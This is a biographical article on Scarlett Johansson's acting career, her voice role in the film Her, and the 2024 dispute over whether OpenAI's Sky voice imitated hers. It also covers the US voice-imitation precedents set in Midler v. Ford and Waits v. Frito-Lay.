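# Scarlett Johansson: acting career and path into the debates over AI

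## What has Scarlett Johansson done on stage, on screen and as a producer?

Scarlett Johansson, born in New York City in 1984, is an American actor, producer and director. She has worked in film since she was nine, won a Tony Award on Broadway and a BAFTA (the main British film award), and played the spy Black Widow in eight Marvel superhero films. Her connection to debates about artificial intelligence began with *Her* (2013), in which she voiced an operating system that a lonely man falls in love with. In 2024 she objected publicly when OpenAI gave its chatbot, ChatGPT, a voice resembling her own after she had declined to record one. She has also spoken out about AI imitations of real people more generally.

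### From child parts to adult leads

Johansson grew up in Manhattan and wanted to perform from an early age. She enrolled at the Lee Strasberg Theatre Institute and auditioned for commercials, but soon lost interest in them because she "didn't want to promote Wonder Bread". Her first stage part was a two-line role in *Sophistry*, an off-Broadway play with Ethan Hawke. Her first film was the comedy *North* (1994), in which she played John Ritter's daughter.

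Two years later she had a leading role in *Manny & Lo* (1996) as Amanda, an eleven-year-old on the run from foster care with her pregnant teenage sister. Mick LaSalle, reviewing the film for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, noticed her "peaceful aura" and thought she could become an important actor if she kept it through puberty. The part earned her a nomination at the Independent Spirit Awards, which honour low-budget American films.

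*The Horse Whisperer* (1998) brought her a much larger audience. She plays a teenager hurt in a riding accident who recovers alongside her injured horse, and most of her scenes require pain and sullenness more than charm. Robert Redford, who directed and starred in the film, described her as "13 going on 30". The credits "introduced" her, although it was her seventh film role. She complained in those years that adults wrote teenagers as mall rats, without depth. *Ghost World* (2001) gave her a better part as Rebecca, a sardonic misfit just out of high school. The director, Terry Zwigoff, cast her from a tape she sent from New York. The film lost money but later gained a cult following, and the Toronto critics gave her their supporting-actress prize. After New York University's arts school rejected her in 2002, she concentrated on film.

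Two films released in 2003 established Johansson as an adult lead. Sofia Coppola had noticed her in *Manny & Lo* and cast her in *Lost in Translation* as Charlotte, a young wife adrift in a Tokyo hotel who befriends a fading film star (Bill Murray). Johansson was 17 during filming, playing a married graduate. The film has little plot, so her performance depends on listening and on small changes of mood. It cost $4 million to make and grossed $119 million. In *Girl with a Pearl Earring* she plays Griet, a servant in the house of the painter Johannes Vermeer, with so little dialogue that Owen Gleiberman of *Entertainment Weekly* called it a "nearly silent performance". The director, Peter Webber, had interviewed 150 actors before choosing her. BAFTA nominated her for best actress in a leading role for both films and gave her the award for *Lost in Translation*. Neither performance received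 an Oscar nomination.

Woody Allen then cast her three times. In *Match Point* (2005) she plays an aspiring actress who begins an affair with a married man in London. Allen had first given the part to Kate Winslet, and made the character American when Johansson took over. The role earned her a Golden Globe nomination and some of the best reviews of her twenties. She had a comic role as a journalism student in *Scoop* (2006), which divided critics. *Vicky Cristina Barcelona* (2008) did better and became one of Allen's most profitable films.

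Her other work in those years was less well received. Anne Billson of *The Daily Telegraph* thought she was miscast in both *The Black Dahlia* and *The Prestige* (2006), and a critic at *Empire* disliked her English accent in the latter. She also made two albums. The first, mostly of Tom Waits songs (2008), reached number 126 on the American chart, and the second, of duets with the songwriter Pete Yorn (2009), reached number 41.

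### Broadway, Marvel and two Oscar nominations

In January 2010 Johansson made her Broadway debut in a revival of Arthur Miller's *A View from the Bridge*. She played Catherine, an orphaned niece whose uncle (Liev Schreiber) loves her in a way he cannot admit. She had hesitated to play a teenager again, but a friend persuaded her to take the part. Ben Brantley of *The New York Times* wrote that her celebrity disappeared into the character, and she won the Tony for best featured actress in a play. Some critics and Broadway actors complained that the Tonys were rewarding Hollywood names. She replied that she understood the frustration but had worked hard for what she had.

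Her second Broadway run was in 2013, as Maggie in Tennessee Williams's *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof*. Maggie has to talk through much of the first act to a husband who barely answers. Reviewers were divided: *Entertainment Weekly* admired Johansson's fighting spirit, while the *Daily News* found her "alarmingly one-note". She has not returned to Broadway since.

Johansson became best known for playing Black Widow, or Natasha Romanoff, a Russian-born spy without superpowers. She got the part in *Iron Man 2* (2010) after Emily Blunt had to drop out. Before she was cast, she had dyed her hair red to persuade the director, Jon Favreau, to choose her. She did stunt and strength training for the role and learned some Russian over the phone for *The Avengers* (2012). Early reviewers complained more about the writing than about her, and two thought *Iron Man 2* gave her little to do but look attractive.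 Later scripts gave her more to do. She and Chris Evans wrote their own dialogue for several of their shared scenes in *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014), and critics singled her out for praise. *Avengers: Endgame* (2019) became the second-highest-grossing film ever made, and she finished playing the role in the character's own film, *Black Widow* (2021).

Between Marvel films she took stranger parts, several of them in science fiction (*Her*, *Under the Skin*, *Lucy* and *Ghost in the Shell*). She also did regular voice work, which had begun with a princess in *The SpongeBob SquarePants Movie* (2004). She later voiced the snake Kaa in *The Jungle Book* and a porcupine guitarist in *Sing* (both 2016), then a show dog in *Isle of Dogs* (2018). In 2018 she also agreed to play Dante "Tex" Gill, a transgender man, in *Rub & Tug*, but left the project after protests over the casting.

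Johansson had her greatest success with awards voters for her work in 2019. In *Marriage Story*, Noah Baumbach's film about a divorce, she has to keep the audience's sympathy through long arguments with Adam Driver in which both characters behave badly. In Taika Waititi's satire *Jojo Rabbit*, she plays a mother in Nazi Germany who hides a Jewish girl at home and clowns around for her fanatical young son. Critics were divided over *Jojo Rabbit* but largely agreed about her performance. The Academy nominated her for best actress for *Marriage Story* and best supporting actress for *Jojo Rabbit*, making her the twelfth performer with two acting nominations in one year, but she won neither award.

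### Producing and directing

Johansson's work behind the camera drew little attention at first. She wrote and directed a short film, *These Vagabond Shoes* (2009), was an executive producer of the documentary *The Whale* (2011), and directed an Ellie Goulding concert film in 2015. She also starred in *Black Widow* and was an executive producer on it, a credit that can cover anything from raising money to shaping the script.

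She then founded a production company, These Pictures, and produced and starred in *Fly Me to the Moon* (2024), a romantic comedy set during the Space Race. She plays a marketing specialist whom the government orders to stage a fake Moon landing in case the real one fails, and Channing Tatum plays the launch director who objects. Critics liked the two leads together more than the film itself, which did poorly at the box office.

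Johansson directed her first feature, *Eleanor the Great* (2025), and did not act in it. June Squibb, then in her nineties, plays a woman who moves to New York after her closest friend dies and passes off the friend's story of surviving the Holocaust as her own. The film premiered at the Cannes festival in May 2025 and opened in American cinemas that September.

Johansson also judges acting offers partly as a producer would. The A.V. Club's *Scarlett Johansson has called out studio execs over "irresponsible" offers*, from November 2026, relays an interview in which she said she asks whether each project has an audience and sometimes tells a studio that it should not make the film at all. Her fees suggest that she applies a different test to small films. She worked on Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City* (2023) for two months at $4,131 a week, after receiving $20 million for *Black Widow*, by Disney's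 account.

### The films of 2025 and after

Johansson plays the lead in *Jurassic World Rebirth*, which opened on 2 July 2025. She had wanted to join the franchise for a decade. Her character, Zora Bennett, is a mercenary hired to collect dinosaur DNA. Reviews ranged from mixed to good, and the film earned $869 million worldwide. According to The A.V. Club, she became the highest-grossing actor in history at that point.

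Articles still repeat that ranking, but it is out of date. In January 2026, with a worldwide total of about $15.4 billion, she was second to Zoe Saldaña, and by November 2026 Tom Holland had passed her as well. These rankings credit each leading actor with a film's whole gross, which favors actors in successful films with large casts. Seven of Johansson's ten biggest films are Marvel films. Two more, *The Jungle Book* and *Sing*, use only her voice, and *Rebirth* is the tenth. In pay, she ranked first among actresses worldwide in 2018, 2019 and 2025.

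James Gray's crime drama *Paper Tiger* had a budget of $15 million. Johansson joined in May 2025 when Anne Hathaway withdrew. She plays Hester Pearl, a mother in 1980s Queens whose husband and brother-in-law are in trouble with Russian gangsters. Hester learns that she has a fatal brain tumour, decides that the men cannot handle the danger, and goes to the FBI herself. David Rooney of *The Hollywood Reporter* wrote that she "has never been better". The film competed at Cannes in May 2026 and reached American cinemas on 13 November. Audiences liked it less than critics did, grading it C+ in exit polls, and it had earned about $5.7 million at the box office by early December. On 2 December the National Board of Review, a New York film organisation, named her best supporting actress. *'Project Hail Mary' Wins Best Film Award From National Board of Review* (Pond, 2026) lists John Malkovich, Sandra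 Hüller and Steve Buscemi as the other acting winners.

Her other 2026 film is *Ray Gunn*, Brad Bird's animated detective story for Netflix, in which she voices Venus Nova. Pearson (2026), in *Why Ray Gunn Actress Scarlett Johansson Keeps Coming Back*, interviewed her about her habit of returning to film noir, the genre of shadowy crime stories that also includes *The Black Dahlia*.

Three more films were on the way in early December 2026, one of them already shot and two still filming:

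- *The Exorcist: Martyrs* is in post-production. Amber T (2026), in *Mike Flanagan's THE EXORCIST*, gives its opening date as 12 March 2027. Johansson leads the cast as Julie Miller, a New York detective who made her name by stopping a satanic serial killer. Thirteen years later, as Parlevliet (2026), in *The Exorcist*, summarises the plot, a new murderer writes her name in blood on the wall of a church crypt.
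- *The Batman: Part II*, directed by Matt Reeves, is still filming, with release due in 2028. The gossip columnist Lainey (2026), in *Will Scarlett Johansson be playing Glinda Dent, Poison Ivy, or someone else*, placed her at work on it in London in July and was still guessing at the role. Her filmography now gives it as Gilda Dent, in the comics the wife of the prosecutor who becomes the villain Two-Face.
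- *Scapegoat*, a secretive project by the horror director Ari Aster, is the newest of them. The September headlines in mxdwn Movies' *Scarlett Johansson Archives* had Jacob Elordi in the cast and Jude Law still negotiating. By 12 November The A.V. Club counted Law as a co-star and expected filming to start soon, and it has since begun. Release is due in 2027.

### Two lawsuits

Johansson had gone to court twice over the use of her name or her work well before her dispute with OpenAI. The first case concerned a 2013 novel by the French writer Grégoire Delacourt, *La première chose qu'on regarde* ("The First Thing We Look At"). In the novel, a young village mechanic opens his door to a woman he takes for Scarlett Johansson, but she is a model who looks exactly like her. Johansson sued the publisher, JC Lattès, for €50,000 (about $68,000), arguing that the book exploited her name, fame and image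 without permission. She also asked the court to block translations and any film adaptation.

In July 2014 the Paris court awarded her €2,500 (about $3,400), a twentieth of what she had sought, because the book attributed love affairs to her that she had never had. It refused to stop translations or a film. The judgment protected her against false statements about her private life but left a novelist free to use her name and build a plot around her double. It was a weak precedent for controlling imitation, though the case showed that she would sue over a fictional lookalike.

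The second case was a contract dispute with Disney. In July 2021, Disney released *Black Widow* in cinemas and on its streaming service Disney+ on the same day, with subscribers paying extra to watch it. Johansson's pay included bonuses tied to cinema takings. She sued later that month, claiming that her contract guaranteed an exclusive cinema release and that the streaming release had cost her those bonuses.

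Disney responded by accusing her of indifference to the "horrific and prolonged" effects of the Covid-19 pandemic. It also disclosed that she had already received $20 million and argued that the streaming release would add to her earnings. Bryan Lourd, co-chairman of the agency that represented her, condemned Disney for attacking her character and publishing her salary. The two sides settled in September on terms they kept private, so no court decided whether her reading of the contract was right. *Variety* later reported that she had received more than $40 million and would go on working with Disney. The suit showed that she would publicly fight one of the largest companies in her industry over who profits when a new technology changes how people watch her work, though it did not involve imitation.

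### What a face and a voice are worth

Johansson has advertised for Calvin Klein, L'Oréal, Louis Vuitton and Moët & Chandon, and in 2014 the drinks-machine maker SodaStream hired her as its first global ambassador. These companies pay for her **likeness**, the features by which the public recognises a person, such as face, voice and name. The **right of publicity** is a person's legal right, mostly under US state law, to control commercial use of their name and likeness. An advertiser who cannot get a star's voice may look for a **soundalike**, a different person whose voice resembles the star's, naturally or by imitation. A **voice clone** is synthetic speech that an AI model produces from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. A **deepfake** is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Recent laws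 and bills use the term **digital replica** for a realistic computer-made version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance.

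## What did she do in Her, and why did the role tie her to AI?

Johansson voices Samantha, a sentient operating system, in *Her* (2013), a science-fiction romance that Spike Jonze wrote and directed. She never appears on screen, and the audience knows the character almost entirely through her voice. The film was a modest success, costing $23 million and earning about $48 million. It has since become a standard comparison for computers that talk like people.

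### The story of Samantha

Theodore Twombly (Joaquin Phoenix) lives in Los Angeles in the near future and writes personal letters for people who cannot write their own. He is lonely, and he keeps putting off signing his divorce papers. He buys a new operating system advertised with the line "It's not an operating system. It's a consciousness." He asks for a female voice, and the system names itself Samantha. In their first conversation, he tells her, "You seem like a person, but you're just a voice in a computer."

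Samantha begins as his assistant. According to Grantland's *Boy Uploads Girl*, she sorts his emails, looks things up, proofreads his letters and arranges a date for him. The date ends badly when he hesitates to promise the woman a second meeting. Soon afterwards he and Samantha have sex by talking to each other, and they become a couple. His writing and mood improve.

Theodore's wife, Catherine, is appalled that he is dating a computer and tells him he cannot handle real emotions. Samantha senses that the remark has hurt him and recruits a human volunteer, Isabella, to act as her body. Theodore cannot go through with it, and Isabella leaves in distress. He and Samantha quarrel but later make up.

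Samantha's abilities grow as the film goes on. She composes piano music, including a piece about what it feels like to be on the beach with Theodore. *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?* (The Ringer, 2023) opens with this scene. Samantha also collects the best of his letters into a book and gets a publisher to accept it. She and other operating systems build a "hyper-intelligent" version of the British philosopher Alan Watts. The operating systems then upgrade themselves so that they no longer need matter to think.

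During that upgrade she goes offline, and Theodore panics. When she comes back, he learns that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. She insists this only makes her love him more. Later she tells him all the operating systems are leaving for somewhere she cannot explain. He writes Catherine a letter of apology and gratitude, finally in his own voice, and watches the sunrise with his friend Amy, who has also lost an operating system she was close to.

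### An ambivalent film

Samantha does Theodore good, but she also breaks his heart because she outgrows him, though she neither malfunctions nor means him harm. Reviewers disagreed about how to take this. Film Comment described a "scary, sobering parable about the psychological toll of loneliness", while Slant Magazine expressed surprise that Jonze avoided cynicism and took the romance at least half seriously. A separate Film Comment review, *Film of the Week*, compared the film with *Ruby Sparks* (2012), in which a novelist's dream woman comes to life and gradually escapes his control. Jonze would not settle the question, telling W, "I'm trying to explore all the different ways of thinking about it."

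Later references to the film tend to leave out this ambivalence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the word "her" around the launch of a talking version of ChatGPT in 2024. At a software conference in New York in June 2026, Jonze described the awkwardness of being complimented on Samantha's "incredible user interface", according to Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind ‘Her,’ Warns of ‘Manipulative’ AI Chatbot Design*. He said that today's chatbots resemble Samantha only on the surface, and that he had wanted audiences to feel she had autonomy. He described AIs that pretend to be human as manipulative.

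Comparisons with real products work best for the first half of the film, where Samantha is a charming assistant. A writer for Tech Policy Press, who rewatched the film after the dispute over ChatGPT's voice, found that half "frighteningly close" to the present and the rest "deeply off". Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* (2025) argued that no company's business model would allow it to build Samantha. The ending supports that argument, because Samantha leaves and few companies would sell a companion that was free to leave its customers.

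### Replacing Samantha Morton

Jonze had the idea for Her in the early 2000s, when he tried a website that let visitors exchange messages with an AI. He recalled that it thrilled him for about twenty seconds, and then he saw how it worked.

Jonze shot the film in mid-2012 with the English actress Samantha Morton, not Johansson, as the voice of Samantha. Morton worked on set every day from a small soundproof booth of black plywood, and at Jonze's suggestion she and Phoenix avoided seeing each other. They heard each other through earpieces. "A lot of what he did was listen to her," Jonze said in an NPR interview that WGBH (2013) published.

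The problem emerged during editing. In Contention's *'Her' Q&A* (2013) reports that Jonze said at a November 2013 screening that what he and Morton had done together "wasn't working for what the character needed". He has given little more detail. When reporters at the New York Film Festival asked about the recasting, according to PopEntertainment, he praised both women's contributions to the film and said he would rather not say more.

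*Samantha Morton reveals how she feels about being replaced by Scarlett Johansson* relays a 2026 podcast interview in which Morton offered a possible clue to why she was replaced. She said that her Samantha was English and that she wished she had had another chance to record the part in an American accent, but she did not say that Jonze had objected to the accent. "A little sad would be an understatement," she said of losing the role, though she also praised Johansson's "beautiful voice". Morton is credited as an associate producer on the film.

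Jonze met Johansson in spring 2013, and they spent four months on the part. The recasting became public that June, when The Playlist's *It Turns Out That Scarlett Johansson Replaced Samantha Morton* relayed a Vulture report. According to Time, Jonze first wanted an unknown actress, or one willing to go uncredited, so that the audience would not picture anyone in particular. He dropped that plan because he liked Johansson.

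This decision did much to tie her to AI. Jonze had deliberately given Samantha no face or avatar, but many viewers could now picture Johansson's face. Olivia Wilde, who plays the blind date, argued at the New York press conference that the film changes even a familiar voice, because each viewer turns Samantha into a personal ideal. That may be true during the film, but afterwards people who wanted to describe a warm, flirtatious computer could use Johansson's name.

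Johansson expected about four days of recording, but it "turned into a really involved process" at a studio in Hollywood, she told the director Darren Aronofsky in Interview's *Scarlett Johansson*. Phoenix came in for several sessions and played scenes with her in the room. At other times she acted opposite Jonze or a playback. Even so, in Entertainment Tonight's *Scarlett Johansson on the Making of 'Her'*, she remembered much of the work as "a very isolated experience".

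Samantha is only a voice, so the editors could change her lines without changing the picture. ArtsJournal's *Spike Jonze Makes Amazing Movies* quotes one of the editors, Eric Zumbrunnen, comparing this to reshooting a character "as many times as you'd like". Jonze filmed some new scenes in August 2013 but kept much of the original footage (SBS, 2014). In that footage, Phoenix is reacting to Morton, while the audience hears Johansson. Johansson and Phoenix also sing a duet in the film, "The Moon Song", which earned its writers, Karen O and Jonze, an Oscar nomination.

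### Can a voice win an acting award?

Critics who disliked the film often made an exception for Johansson. Stephanie Zacharek of *The Village Voice* complained that Jonze could barely move beyond his premise, but wrote that *Her* "might have been unbearable without her". Peter Travers of *Rolling Stone* called the performance a "vocal tour de force". *The Austin Chronicle* described her voice as "cozy but with a kick, like toasted marshmallow and spiked hot chocolate". In *Could It Be Her Voice?*, the behavioural scientist Schroeder (2014) looked to the voice to explain why a character without a body seems human.

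In November 2013 the Rome Film Festival named Johansson best actress, which set off talk of an Oscar. Later that month the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, which then ran the Golden Globes, declared her ineligible for best supporting actress. TheWrap's *Golden Globes to Scarlett Johansson* confirmed with a source there that the association's rules barred voice performances from the acting categories. Time reported that the film's distributor, Warner Bros., appealed and lost.

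The ruling had precedent, as the Globes had already disqualified Andy Serkis's motion-capture work, in which a computer-generated body covers the actor's own, according to In Contention's *Roundup* (2013). But they had given Robin Williams a special award for voicing the genie in *Aladdin*, as mxdwn pointed out, so they could honour a voice performance, at least outside the regular competition.

The Week's *Why Scarlett Johansson's ineligibility for a Golden Globe threatens the future* called the decision "a big mistake". The case against the rule is stronger for *Her* than for most cartoons, because Samantha is half of the couple in a live-action romantic drama and Johansson has to play her without a face, drawn or real. Defenders of the rule can answer that film acting normally involves a body, and that an editor who can replace any line contributes unusually much to a voice performance.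 Zumbrunnen's account of the editing partly supports that answer.

Despite the rule, she remained eligible for the Screen Actors Guild Awards and the Oscars, but was nominated for neither. An Oscar nomination would have been the first for a voice-only part. She won best supporting actress at the Saturn Awards, which honour science fiction, fantasy and horror. Jonze won the Oscar for best original screenplay.

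### Clones, aliens and cyborgs

Samantha was one of several artificial or altered characters Johansson played between 2005 and 2017:

- In *The Island* (2005) she is a clone who discovers that her makers plan to harvest her organs for the woman she duplicates.
- In *Under the Skin* (2013) she is an alien in a woman's body who drives around Scotland picking up men. The part is almost the reverse of Samantha, with few lines and a great deal of watching.
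- In *Lucy* (2014) a drug leaks into her character's body and expands her mental powers until, like Samantha, she no longer needs a body.
- In *Ghost in the Shell* (2017) she is Major Mira Killian, a cyborg with a human brain in an artificial body, who hunts terrorists for the government.

None of these four characters is an artificial intelligence, but they made it easier to think of her as the face of science fiction about people who are created or altered.

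*Ghost in the Shell* also led to the most serious casting dispute of Johansson's career to that point. The film adapts a Japanese manga whose heroine is Motoko Kusanagi, and critics accused the studio of whitewashing, or casting white actors as characters of other races. Anger grew in April 2016 when the website ScreenCrush reported that the filmmakers had commissioned visual-effects tests to make Johansson look East Asian. Paramount replied that the tests were brief and had not involved her.

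She answered that she "certainly would never presume to play another race of a person". She added that diversity mattered in Hollywood and that a franchise led by a woman was a rare opportunity. Mamoru Oshii, who directed the 1995 animated version, defended the casting by arguing that the Major's body and name are both assumed, so the role didn't require an Asian actress.

The plot weakens her answer, because Killian learns that her memories are false and that she was once a Japanese girl named Motoko, whose brain the company took. Johansson was therefore playing a Japanese woman in a white body, and the Media Action Network for Asian Americans accused her of lying. The twist is less of a problem for Oshii's argument, which concerns only the body. But his argument does not explain why a company in a largely Asian future city would build its ideal body white, a point the Japanese-American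 actress Atsuko Okatsuka made about the film. Casting a star did not make the film a hit, either. It grossed $169.8 million on a budget of $110 million, and a Paramount executive thought the controversy had hurt its reviews.

### A robot on a balcony

Ricky Ma, a 42-year-old product and graphic designer in Hong Kong, spent a year and a half and more than $50,000 building a life-sized female robot whose face looked like Johansson's. He built it on the balcony of his home and called it Mark 1. He said he had modelled it on a Hollywood star whom he would not name. Reuters photographed the robot on 31 March 2016.

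*Scarlett Johansson lookalike robot created by Hong Kong man in his flat* (Bolton, 2016) and CBS News' *Meet the Scarlett Johansson humanoid* both named Johansson in their headlines. The link rests on the robot's resemblance to her and on agreement in the press, since Ma never confirmed it in those reports. He told Dazed that he was fulfilling a childhood dream, inspired by Japanese comics in which children played with robots.

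Mark 1 could track faces and colours and respond to programmed commands that Ma spoke into a microphone. It was far less capable of conversation than Samantha, and it was famous for its looks. Alex Lo, a columnist at the *South China Morning Post*, nevertheless linked the robot to the film that year, and wrote that Johansson had lately been "part of a global debate about artificial intelligence and robotics".

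## Did OpenAI copy her voice for ChatGPT's Sky?

OpenAI very probably did not make Sky, one of ChatGPT's first five voices, from recordings of Johansson. Months before it approached her, it had hired another actress, whose natural voice sounds like Sky. It is less clear whether anyone at the company wanted a voice that would remind people of *Her*. The dispute never went to court.

### From casting call to withdrawal

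In early 2023 OpenAI and outside casting directors drew up criteria for ChatGPT's voices, including warmth, charisma and "an approachable voice that inspires trust". According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting call went out on 10 May and brought in more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team cut these to 14 and presented its favourites to OpenAI, whose staff picked the final five: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The actors flew to San Francisco in June and July to record.

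Altman spoke to Johansson and her team on 11 September 2023. By her account, he wanted to hire her to voice ChatGPT and told her that she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives" and that people would find her voice comforting. OpenAI describes a smaller job, as a sixth voice alongside its existing five. She declined a week later through her agent, for what she called personal reasons.

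OpenAI released the five voices on 25 September. *The Washington Post* wrote at the time that Sky "sounds somewhat similar to Scarlett Johansson" and mentioned *Her*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The comparison got little attention for nearly eight months.

Altman contacted Johansson's team again on 10 May 2024 to ask whether she might reconsider. On 13 May OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o speaking in Sky's voice. The model could handle interruptions and adapt to a speaker's tone. Johansson said the second approach came two days before the demonstration, but by OpenAI's dates it was three. Euronews (2024) quotes her as saying, "Before we could connect, the system was out there." On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted a single word on X, "her". He had already named *Her* as his favourite film about AI and praised it as prophetic.

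Her lawyers sent Altman and OpenAI two letters asking exactly how they had created the voice. OpenAI says its talks with her team began on 15 May. *Saturday Night Live* joked about the resemblance that weekend, and on 19 May OpenAI paused Sky.

Johansson issued her public statement the next day, after an NPR reporter asked her representatives about the new voice. Allyn (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson demands answers about the voice for ChatGPT's personal assistant*, called the statement "a bit of a bombshell" because it disclosed both of Altman's offers. Johansson wrote that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that he would pursue a voice so "eerily similar" to hers that close friends and news outlets could not tell the difference. She read his post as a hint that the similarity was intentional. She added that OpenAI had taken the voice down "reluctantly", and she wanted a full account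 of how it had made Sky.

Altman replied the same day that the voice was not Johansson's and that OpenAI had never intended it to resemble hers. He said the company had cast the Sky actor "before any outreach to Ms. Johansson" and had paused the voice out of respect for her. He apologised for not communicating better. OpenAI also said that AI voices should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice, and that Sky's was the natural speaking voice of a different professional actress. It would not name her, citing her privacy.

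### Whose recordings OpenAI used

Some people on social media suspected that OpenAI had built Sky from the soundtrack of *Her* or other recordings of Johansson. The best evidence against this is The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024), which drew on casting documents, recordings, and interviews with the Sky actress's agent and people involved in the casting. OpenAI hired the actress in June 2023. The newspaper's reporters listened to brief recordings of her first voice test and judged her natural voice identical to Sky's.

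The actress remained anonymous but wrote in a statement released through her agent that the backlash sometimes "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice", and that people who know her well had never compared her to Johansson. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, said she had played the actors a sample AI version of their voices to show how realistic the technology could sound, and had offered them the chance to withdraw if it made them uncomfortable.

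OpenAI had an obvious interest in the documents it chose to share, and the agent spoke on condition of anonymity. The voice test is harder to dismiss, because if the actress already sounded like Sky before OpenAI made Sky, the company did not need Johansson's recordings. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reported another comparison that also suggested OpenAI had not copied her voice, and included a clip in which the software engineer Peter Marreck compared Sky with a clone he had made of Johansson's voice. Neither the *Post*'s reporters nor the people who compared the voices inspected the recordings on which OpenAI trained its system, so a small doubt remains.

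### Whether OpenAI wanted a resemblance

The timing also favors OpenAI. It hired the Sky actress in June and Johansson turned it down in September, so it cannot have hired the actress as a substitute after Johansson's refusal. In its casting flier, OpenAI asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. It did not ask for anyone like Johansson. According to the agent, OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress.

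Jang told the *Post* that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was solely in charge of the decision, and that Altman spent much of the casting period on a world tour. Murati told NPR that she had not known what Johansson's voice sounded like until people began comparing it with Sky's.

None of this rules out an influence from the film. OpenAI could have wanted a voice like Samantha's before it thought of hiring Johansson, and "warm" and "charismatic" describe both Samantha and most people's idea of a good assistant. NPR's reporting did not establish whether Altman had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as a model. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought the second approach to Johansson would be a problem for OpenAI. If it never meant Sky to sound like her, he asked, "Why are you reaching out to her two days before?"

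OpenAI could answer that it wanted Johansson as an additional voice, and that her fame would have been valuable whatever Sky sounded like. Altman's post could also have been innocent, since *Her* is the obvious film to mention when a computer starts to chat like a person.

But casting the voice and demonstrating it publicly were separate decisions, a year apart. In May 2024, three days after again asking Johansson to record a voice, OpenAI demonstrated the one of its five voices that a national newspaper had already likened to hers. Its chief executive then posted the title of her film. Even if the casting was innocent, someone at OpenAI may have noticed the resemblance by then and been glad of it. The published evidence covers the casting far better than the demonstration.

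### What listeners heard

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure how closely Sky resembled Johansson's voice. *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (Connecticut Public, 2024) reports that the researchers used several AI models to compare audio of Sky from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. The models scored Johansson's voice as closer to Sky than 98% of the others. About a dozen actresses scored as close or closer, and Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often ranked above her.

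The researchers also estimated the length of the throat, mouth and nasal passages that would produce each voice, and got the same result for Sky and Johansson. But Sky is slightly higher in pitch, and Johansson is slightly breathier. Sky is also more expressive than Johansson is in *Her*, and much more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

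These results make it hard to accept Jang's view that Sky sounds nothing like Johansson, although Jang did grant that the two voices share a breathiness and huskiness. They do not establish that anyone mistook Sky for Johansson. The main evidence for that is Johansson's own statement about friends and news outlets, and Allyn's report that Johansson's family had contacted her to ask whether the voice was hers. Most of the public comparisons were weaker evidence, since people said only that Sky sounded like Johansson or like Samantha. A survey that played the voice to people who had not heard about the controversy would have tested confusion better than any acoustic score.

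### Two singers and their soundalikes

The closest American precedents concern advertisements. In 1985 Ford's agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the original singers of 1970s hits for a series of television commercials. Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he learned it was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backing singers for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record".

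Midler sued. The trial judge likened the defendants to "the average thief" but found no law against what they had done. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge Noonan (1988) decided the appeal under California's common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. He held that a company commits a wrong when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court sent the case back for trial, where company officials conceded that Hedwig had been told to imitate Midler, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Midler won $400,000.

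Noonan first ruled out two other claims for Midler: copyright, because nobody can copyright a voice, and California's publicity statute, because it forbids using a person's actual voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. So it matters legally whose recordings OpenAI used. If it had trained Sky on Johansson's, she could have argued under the statute that it had used her own voice. If it used another actress's, she would have needed the common-law claim, in which the defendant's intention counts.

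Tom Waits, whose songs make up most of Johansson's first album, brought the second case. He had said publicly for years that musicians should not do commercials. Frito-Lay's agency, Tracy-Locke, based a radio advertisement for Doritos on his song "Step Right Up" and hired Stephen Carter, a fan who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of him. The musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. The agency's producer recorded another version with a different singer as a precaution, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's.

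A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice. It added $100,000 under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, because the advertisement implied that he endorsed the product. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*, Judge Boochever (1992) upheld everything except the $100,000, because it would have paid Waits twice for the same services.

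The judge in the Waits trial also set a demanding test of resemblance. He told the jury that the imitation had to be good enough to make people who knew Waits's voice believe he was singing, and that it was "not enough that they were reminded of plaintiff". The appeals court noted that this added a requirement of actual confusion to the *Midler* rule, and declined to say whether the addition was correct.

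### The test applied to Sky

Johansson would have had little trouble showing that her voice is distinctive and widely known. She won a best-actress prize in Rome for a role in which she is heard but never seen. OpenAI could have pointed to the high scores for Hathaway and Russell, but those are more relevant to whether Sky's voice identifies Johansson than to whether her own voice is distinctive. If software often matches Sky more closely with those two actresses than with Johansson, OpenAI can argue that it used a common type of voice.

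A second difficulty is that *Midler* protects "a professional singer". Johansson has made albums, but her complaint concerned speech. OpenAI could have argued for a literal reading, since Noonan stressed how narrow his ruling was. Her best reply is that his reasoning starts from speech, with the point that we recognise a friend on the phone from a few words. He also discussed a 1962 case in which a court allowed the comic actor Bert Lahr to sue for unfair competition over an imitation of his voice in a cartoon advertisement for a cleaning product. That was a different legal claim from Midler's, but it concerned an actor's voice.

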